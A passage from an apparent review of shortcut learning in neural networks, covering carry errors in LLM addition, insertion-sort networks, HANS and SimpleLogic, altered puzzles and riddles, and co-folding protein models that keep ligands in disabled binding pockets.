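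Of these neurons, 91% followed simple patterns. One was active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it made those answers more likely. Others responded to even numbers or to numbers with a particular remainder after division. These rules can give the answer only in combination. For example, if one rule favors numbers from 150 to 180, another favors 140 to 160, and a third favors numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

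Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test the idea, they disabled all the neurons that implemented a given rule. On problems the rule covered, accuracy fell an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules also favored the right answer.

Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. No single structure, such as a long carry, therefore explains the errors. The experiment is a poor test of long carries, because each answer was a single token of at most three or four digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

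Other studies describe the computation differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating along it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for separate digit positions, even in models that store several digits in one token. These findings may be compatible with partial rules. A neuron that responds to a particular last digit could be detecting a position on the helix.

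Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Quirke and colleagues summarize the addition method reported in that paper as lookup tables combined with an estimate of the answer's size. Such an estimate is usually enough to determine whether there is a carry, but it helps least when the carry depends on a distant column.

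### Estimating the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, measured this effect in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They define a quantity Φ for each position in the answer, where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The incoming carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the first digit of 44445 + 55555, Φ is exactly 1, so there is a carry. For 44445 + 55554, Φ is 0.99999, so there is none. A model that only estimates Φ can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

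Qwen3-4B made most of its carry errors where Φ was close to a whole number. The pattern roughly matched what random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the model's estimate of Φ would produce. When a carry depends on what lies beyond two columns that each sum to 9, Φ is within 0.01 of 1, so with this much noise the model would be close to guessing. Wen and colleagues could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its internal state in the direction of a larger carry, and states near a boundary needed a smaller push.

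The model's internal values often contained enough information to correct a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues trained one small classifier to read the column sum from them and another to read Φ, then changed the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The carry was the main source of error. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised the share to 96.0%, while doing the same for the column sum raised it to only 90.5%.

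*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation: language models look only one digit ahead to anticipate a carry. The two accounts make similar predictions, since each further column affects Φ only a tenth as much as the one before it. But noise would produce occasional errors on many sums, while a strict one-digit limit would produce the same errors every time.

Large commercial models have made errors that look more like noise. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers. Most wrong answers contained either an alignment error, where the model shifted one number relative to the other, or what the researchers call a close carry error. A close carry error means carrying when a column, including any incoming carry, adds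 up to 9, or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. These two types accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5. Claude made mostly carry errors, while the other two made mostly alignment errors.

About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10 in this sense. Bie and colleagues found that models seemed to fail on each one more or less independently. If the chance of failing on one is p, the chance of getting all n of these columns right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a 75-digit sum, which has about 15 of them, would come out right about 86% of the time.

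### When long chains are not the hardest sums

The order in which a model computes the digits also matters. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order and usually start with those they are most confident about. These models often failed on long carry chains. Forcing one model to start with the units digit restored its accuracy on these sums, but another model still made many errors.

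Long carry chains may even be easy for a model that writes out its calculation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares models from three stages of training. All three did best on sums where a carry crossed every column, with accuracies from 96.8% to 100%. They did worst on sums with digits that looked like a long chain but did not form one, scoring 65.6% to 73.8%. A carry through every column may be easier to recognize because it forms a regular pattern. If so, the models may have scored low on the misleading sums because they relied partly on how a long chain looks.

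Current models rarely make mistakes on random sums of moderate length. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten of them on 220 problems, which were sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. If the digits were random, the results also provide little evidence about long carries, because 20 random sums of 1,000 digits together contain on average only about one carry that passes through four or more columns.

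The same problem affects tests of rules designed on purpose. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write the weights for addition directly into two small language models, without training them on sums. All ten versions scored 100% on 3,000 random sums of up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that they can fail when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the version, each add up to 9. A test of 3,000 such random sums has only about a one in four chance of including even a run of five.

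Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by limiting the network's input. A small model receives one column at a time, with its two digits and any incoming carry, and outputs a digit and a new carry. Ordinary code records both and moves to the next column. Addition has only 242 possible inputs to this model, and the model gets all of them right, so the system is correct on sums of any length as long as the surrounding code works. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests could give this guarantee in general if each step also had access to the earlier steps, as it does when a language model writes out its reasoning.

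### Teaching a network to follow insertion sort

Networks trained on addition usually learn from the answers alone. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers try to teach networks a known procedure by also training them on its intermediate steps. A network that learned to carry out each step correctly could repeat the steps as often as needed and handle inputs much longer than those in training.

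Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied this with insertion sort. The algorithm goes through the list from left to right and swaps each number with its left neighbor as long as that neighbor is larger. For example, in the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops next to the 2.

The experiments began with a standard network from CLRS, a benchmark for networks that learn to execute algorithms. The network treats each number as a node in a graph, and every node exchanges information with every other node at each step. The benchmark supplies "hints", which describe the state of the algorithm after each step, and the training loss includes errors on both the hints and the final order. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the final order dropped quickly, but the loss on the hints hardly changed and the network predicted them poorly throughout.

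Mylonas and Spyropoulos found how early the network had the final order by applying its readout to its internal state after each step. The table gives the results for 64 lists of 16 numbers.

| Step | Lists already decoded as sorted | Lists insertion sort had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | not reported here | 5 |
| 15 | not reported here | 64 |

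The experiment does not show what the network did instead of insertion sort. It may have counted, for each number, how many others were smaller, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. Since every node can exchange information with every other, this could take very few steps. The test used only lists of the training length, so it doesn't show whether the network's method fails on longer ones.

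Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network with much less freedom to find its own method. Each number can exchange information directly only with its neighbors, so values can move only one place at a time. After every step, the network must reduce each position's state to one of six roles, such as "left number in the current comparison" or "no role", so it can't carry a half-finished answer forward in its internal values. The network also receives the result of each comparison as an input, so it doesn't have to learn how to compare numbers.

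When a number reaches its place in the list, the next number, which may be many positions away, has to start moving. An extra node therefore collects information from the whole list and sends it to every position. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained this node specifically to detect whether the current number had finished moving.

After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers correctly. Without the specific training for the extra node, it sorted none of them correctly, even the lists of 16. The network had the information it needed, and its training still covered every role and every swap, but it did not learn to use that information.

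The addition networks learned a more reliable rule on their own once they had a second layer and enough hard examples. For the sorting network, the designers had to supply the roles, the comparisons and the signal to move on. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that their design is specific to insertion sort, and that another algorithm would need its own roles and its own way of sharing information.

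## Judging sentences by shared words and logic puzzles by counting rules

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A network that predicts implication whenever the words match gets the second pair wrong, but such pairs are rare in the usual training data, and language models have learned to rely on matching words.

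In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". MNLI, a widely used training set, contains 392,702 such pairs from several genres of text.

### Three rules based on shared words

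McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined three simple rules that a model might use to detect entailment.

| Rule | The premise implies any … | Example where the rule is right | Example where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | sentence made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
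| Subsequence | unbroken stretch of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | complete grammatical unit within it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. The overlap rule is right on 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and wrong on 261, a success rate of 89%. The other two rules are right on about 95% of the pairs they apply to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could handle them with a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000.

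McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models use these rules. It contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The rules give the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. The nouns and verbs go together plausibly in any order, so a model can't succeed just by judging which sentence sounds likely. HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as a single answer, so random guessing gets 50% right.

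The strongest model tested was BERT, a Google transformer first trained on a large amount of text, mainly by filling in missing words. After further training on MNLI, it scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS.

| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

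Three other models scored 11% or less wherever the rules were wrong, even though one of them received the grammatical structure of each sentence as input.

BERT did not always follow the rules. It correctly labeled clauses starting with a word like "if" or "unless" as not necessarily true about half the time. But it scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

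People find some HANS sentences hard too. Crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from judging sentences by shared words.

Earlier research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it could probably tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned from MNLI how this distinction affects what a sentence implies. If so, BERT learned a procedure shortcut, since it used the relevant words but skipped the step of working out who did what to whom.

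### Adding the missing sentences to training

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs, built from the HANS templates, to the training data, making it about 8% larger. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have achieved this by memorizing the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out. In one run they left out the pairs with swapped subject and object, and BERT still got all those pairs right because it had learned from the other templates that shared words are not enough.

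The added examples made BERT worse on some passive sentences, however. When trained on MNLI alone, it had always recognized that a premise like "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". The researchers then added passive examples to the training data, but only ones in which the premise does not imply the hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on pairs like the first fell from 100% to 0%. The added examples had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, because BERT now treated a passive premise as never implying the hypothesis.

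The additions also helped on a separate test of comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not nastier than the dog" implies the reverse. When the right answer was "no", BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Like the Go programs, BERT handled the structures in its new training data much more reliably than related ones. Researchers can also give rare examples more weight instead of writing new ones.

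### One hundred copies of BERT

These results came from a single trained copy of BERT. For a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies on MNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which produces the answer.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
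|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule is wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence rule is wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent rule is wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI examples. Nobody could have told from their MNLI scores that one copy always failed on swapped sentences while another got two-thirds of them right. Even the best copy did only moderately better than guessing on those sentences, so none had fully learned the intended rule.

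*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the copies into a group that used grammar with some success and a group that treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. The two groups occupy separate low-loss regions of parameter space, so gradually changing a copy from one kind into the other would raise its loss along the way. Small random differences at the start of training apparently determined which region a copy ended up in.

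### Puzzles that need only logic

Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous, and some MNLI labels are debatable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, avoided this problem with a set of artificial puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice, some rules, and a question. For example:

- Facts: Alice is smart. Alice is cautious.
- Rules: If smart, then evil. If evil and cautious, then sad. If happy, then kind.
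- Question: Is Alice sad?

The adjectives have no meaning beyond what the rules give them, and anything that the facts and rules don't prove counts as false. A method called forward chaining always finds the answer. It starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are already proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here "smart" gives "evil" in the first round, and "evil" and "cautious" give "sad" in the second, so the answer is yes, at a reasoning depth of two. Nothing proves "happy", so Alice is not kind.

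SimpleLogic puzzles have between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules, and a depth of at most six. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand to prove that it is large enough to solve all of them. In their version, the first layer reads the puzzle and each later layer does one round of forward chaining. BERT therefore has enough layers, and the question is whether training finds this solution.

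Two methods generate the training puzzles. In the rule-priority method, a program picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. In the label-priority method, it first randomly assigns true or false to each adjective and then picks facts and rules consistent with those assignments. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, so they differ only in how often they produce each one.

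Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each method and trained one copy of BERT on each set.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
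| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The networks did very well on new puzzles from the source they were trained on, but sometimes little better than chance on puzzles from the other source. A network that had learned forward chaining would have done equally well on both.

Training on both kinds together seemed to solve the problem, since BERT then scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new puzzles from the same mixture. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly adjusted the label-priority method so that puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs, BERT's score fell from 98.1% at depth zero to 55.2% at depth six.

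### How the number of rules gives away the answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT relies on statistical cues, the simplest of which is the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but can never undo a proof, so the answer is more likely to be yes in puzzles with more rules.

A small example shows how strong this cue can be. Suppose there are only three adjectives (smart, evil and sad) and Alice is smart. The question is whether she is sad. If each rule has one condition, there are six possible rules, such as "if smart, then evil". Alice is sad if the puzzle includes "if smart, then sad", or if it includes both "if smart, then evil" and "if evil, then sad". The table counts every possible set of rules.

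| Number of rules | Possible sets | Sets that prove "sad" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A network could answer "yes" whenever there are three or more rules and "no" otherwise, without reading any of them. If each number of rules is equally common, it would be right 85% of the time.

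The number of rules is also a strong cue in the real puzzles. In the rule-priority set, the answer was yes for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-priority set. They discarded puzzles until "yes" and "no" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80, a range that covers 90% of the puzzles. At depth six, the BERT trained on the original set scored 95.5% on original puzzles but 88.3% on balanced ones. A BERT trained on the balanced set scored 97.0% on original puzzles and 94.4% on balanced ones. The balanced puzzles seem slightly harder in themselves, but this doesn't account for the first model's whole 7.2-point drop.

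Training on the balanced set also raised accuracy on label-priority puzzles at depth six, from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had evidently used the number of rules as a cue, but most of the gap remained after balancing removed it.

### Why researchers can't remove every cue

The number of rules is one of many cues. More facts also make a "yes" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely because they have more conditions to satisfy. Combining cues makes the answer even easier to guess. In the rule-priority set, the answer was yes for 90.8% of puzzles with 15 facts. This rose to 97.5% for those whose average rule length also fell in a narrow range, and to 99.1% for those within that group that had exactly 58 rules.

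Balancing such a group requires a lot of extra data. If a share p of its puzzles have the answer "yes", only 1 − p have the answer "no", but the balanced group needs half of each. To keep the group the same size, one has to generate this many times as many puzzles:

0.5 / (1 − p)

For p = 97.5%, this is 20 times as many, and for p = 99.1%, about 56 times. Each further cue pushes p closer to 100% and raises this multiple, and some other combinations of cues may be even more unbalanced. Researchers also can't balance a cue they haven't thought of.

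These cues follow from the logic of the puzzles, whereas the link between hospital and pneumonia in the X-ray study was an accident of data collection. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the cues in any puzzle set that nobody has deliberately designed to prevent them. They conclude that learning to reason from examples is difficult in general, but their evidence comes from one older model that learned only from final answers and had to answer in a single pass. The small addition networks did learn to follow most long carries once they had a second layer and more hard examples.

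### Famous puzzles made trivial

Current language models are much larger than BERT, are trained on far more text, and can write out their reasoning. Researchers often test them for shortcuts by altering a problem that the models have probably seen many times. A model that recognizes a famous puzzle and gives the usual answer is nearly always right, because people seldom change the puzzle, but it is wrong when someone has changed a detail that affects the answer.

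In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can all of them end up the same color?

The answer is no. Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up the same color, two of the counts must reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple one can meet a yellow one and the answer is yes.

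| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Models often reused parts of the original puzzle's solution. On the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 repeated a version of the original argument, found that it ruled nothing out, and answered yes without showing how the chameleons could all become the same color. The answer was correct, so checking only the final answer would have missed this gap in the reasoning.

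Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans. All nine models tested did better on these than on the versions with the familiar wording. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors but not all, since even the best model, o3, scored only 80% on the rewritten puzzles.

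*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same kind of mistake on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Longer reasoning doesn't always prevent it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changes the Fibonacci puzzle about breeding rabbits so that the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that their number stays the same. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the familiar pattern of growth.

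### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people on 30 pairs of riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each. The table gives results for four of the models.

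| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as a trick question. To test whether the models had memorized the originals, the researchers gave each one the first 40% of every original riddle and prompted it to continue word for word. A model that recited a riddle more accurately was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version.

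However, models that have memorized the original riddles don't always make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the originals almost perfectly, but Gemini answered 86.0% of the altered riddles correctly and Claude only 34.6%.

A fair objection is that the altered riddles are so strange that someone might reasonably suspect a trick. One describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically sensible, but reply that a careful reader would still check whether there is one. People saw the same wording and mostly answered correctly, which supports this reply.

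Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer to each riddle, but found that several riddles had other valid answers. In the altered cowboy riddle, for example, the horse could be named Sunday and its rider could have left on a Monday. They switched to more lenient scoring, but the models did worse on the altered riddles under both methods. When a change leaves several plausible answers, *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* adds instructions, such as to find the simplest valid solution.

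### Changing names and numbers

Other tests change a problem's details but not the method needed to solve it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school math problems from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. In a separate test, adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than truly reasoning.

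Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test with 20 of the open models. The 5,000 new problems come from only 100 originals, so a model's answers to versions of the same problem are not independent. After accounting for this dependence, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match the originals. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even if the reasoning stays the same. Accounting for this removed the significant difference for four of the eight models. They did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to that result.

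*MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on questions about documents, before and after replacing the people and other entities in the documents with fictitious ones. All nine did significantly worse on questions where the replacement changed the right answer. Only three did significantly worse where the answer stayed the same, and the changes there ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names alone therefore caused most of the models little difficulty.

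### Newer models and longer reasoning

The gap on altered puzzles was already smaller for the stronger models of 2025. On the 64 puzzles that Malek and colleagues rewrote, o3 scored 73% on the famous originals and 75% on the trivial versions with the original wording, so it showed no gap on those versions.

Fascendini and colleagues report that the models in their riddle test answered without extended reasoning, which may have made them look weaker than they are in ordinary use. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much extended reasoning helps one of these models, GPT-5.4, using pairs of logic problems that describe the same arrangement in equivalent wordings, with relations such as "in front of" and "behind". Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 77.1% of the problems in their original wording. The lowest reasoning setting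 raised this by 20.6 points, and at the medium and high settings its results were nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024.

The errors returned at a length of 2,048, where GPT-5.4 at the high setting solved 94.0% of the problems in the original wording but only 65.0% of the equivalent versions. The longest problems were also presented differently, so length may not be the only cause. Still, a model that applied the same correct procedure to both versions should have scored about the same on each.

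*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 Snowflake Sudoku puzzles, an unfamiliar variant of Sudoku with a different layout. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard Snowflake puzzles, usually in under a minute. The two sets of puzzles came from different versions of the generator, so the comparison is not exact.

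The October models had more trouble with a set of extremely hard puzzles in the standard Sudoku format. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50 without giving an answer. If these models relied mainly on having seen a type of puzzle before, the standard format should be easier for them. On these puzzles, they seem to be limited by how much searching the solution requires.

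## Protein structure models that place a molecule where its binding site has been removed

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 learn from data to predict how a drug attaches to a protein. This depends on the forces between thousands of atoms, and finding it out usually takes a laboratory experiment. The models are usually right on standard tests, but when researchers altered proteins so that a molecule should no longer fit, the models often still placed it in the same position.

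### What a co-folding model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Each amino acid has a side chain, a group of atoms that may be large or small, oily or electrically charged. Many proteins have a pocket that holds a smaller molecule, called a ligand. The ligand stays there because it fits and the surrounding atoms attract it. Many drugs work by occupying such a pocket.

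A co-folding model receives a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical structure, and predicts the position of every atom in both. It also uses an alignment, a list of similar sequences from related proteins. One network computes how the parts of the protein and ligand relate to each other. Another starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a structure. Different random starts can give different structures, so researchers often generate 25 and keep the one to which the model gives the highest confidence score.

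The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n]

Here n is the number of atoms in the ligand, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i after the two protein structures are lined up. A prediction normally counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that AlphaFold 3 met this standard for 80.5% of PoseBusters, a common test set, and for 93.2% when it also received the location of the pocket.

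A model could score this well without learning anything about forces. Its training data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Related proteins in the archive often hold similar ligands in the same pocket, so the model could recognize the type of protein and put the ligand where similar ligands usually go. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the PoseBusters structures closely resemble one in the training data, so scores on that test do little to distinguish this shortcut from the intended rule.

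### Altering the pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, 2025) separated the two by altering only the protein's binding pocket. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

Their first example was CDK2, a human enzyme, with its natural ligand ATP. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged side chains help hold it in the pocket. Masters and colleagues identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced all of them in three different ways:

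- **Removal:** every one became glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- **Packing:** every one became phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily side chain should fill the pocket.
- **Inversion:** each became an amino acid with very different size and polarity. Small or polar ones mostly became tryptophan, the largest amino acid, for example.

To check what should happen, the researchers ran simulations that move the atoms according to approximate physical forces. The simulations repeatedly drive the ligand in and out of the pocket to estimate how likely it is to be there.

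| CDK2's pocket | Where the models put ATP | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Close to the measured position (RMSD from 0.2 to 2.2 Å) | 61% |
| Removal | Same binding position in all four, with small changes | 42% |
| Packing | Entirely inside the pocket in two, partly shifted in the others | 0% |
| Inversion | In the original pocket in all four | 0% |

The removal test is weaker evidence than the packing and inversion tests. After removal, ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so the simulation often found it in the pocket, and leaving it there was not clearly a mistake. The packing and inversion predictions are much harder to defend, because the simulations found no binding at all and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Still, the models did not ignore the changes completely. After inversion,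 Boltz-1 and Chai-1 lined up part of ATP with one of the new tryptophans, an arrangement that is favorable in itself.

The four models had trained on the structure of CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a structure absent from their training data, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor. Three of the models put the inhibitor in nearly the same, correct position whether or not the pocket had been altered. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the position wrong even for the unaltered protein. The three correct placements can't reflect simple recall of the MEK1 structure, but they could still reflect recall of related structures. MEK1 belongs to the same large family as CDK2, the kinases, and the inhibitor occupies the pocket where ATP normally binds.

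### How often the ligand stayed in place

Masters and colleagues then tested only AlphaFold 3 on CASF-2016, a standard set of 285 proteins with ligands, using the same three alterations. An RMSD below 2 Å, which normally counts as a success, here meant that the model still placed the ligand in its original position. After each type of alteration, this happened with more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly in the unaltered proteins.

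Even high-confidence predictions often placed the ligand in the altered binding site. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, the ligand was within 2 Å of its original position in 78% of the unaltered proteins and in 42% to 52% of the altered ones, depending on the alteration. If the pocket's side chains had no effect on the predictions, the figure would have stayed at 78%, so AlphaFold 3 did respond to many of the changes.

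Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment is partly responsible. If only a few amino acids change, a database search finds the same related proteins, so much of the model's input stays the same. This is plausible, but *MIRAGE* (2026) suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. It tested Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, with and without an alignment. The alignment raised the success rate from 2% to 46% on 50 targets from unfamiliar protein families, but on familiar families the rate was 66% either way. Boltz-2 could evidently place ligands in familiar proteins using the sequence alone, so it might do the same for an altered protein that is still easy to recognize.

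It is also unclear which proteins are most prone to the error. Masters and colleagues found no relationship between a model's response to the alterations and the number of similar examples in its training data, and no clear difference between protein families.

### Altering the ligand

In another test, Masters and colleagues kept the protein the same and changed the ligand. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through its five alcohol groups. They capped progressively more of these groups with methyl groups, which makes the molecule bulkier and weakens its attraction to the pocket. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 91% to 81% with one cap, 6% with two, and 0% with three or more.

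AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the glucose out gradually as more of its groups were capped, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site when all five were capped. Chai-1 moved it away completely after the first cap. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their own simulation glucose with one cap should usually still bind, so the response came too early. Sensitivity to a change therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the physics.

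The researchers also replaced ATP's negatively charged end with positively charged groups, which the positive pocket of CDK2 should repel. In the simulations, the altered molecule never occupied ATP's original position. At a charge of +3, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly moved it.

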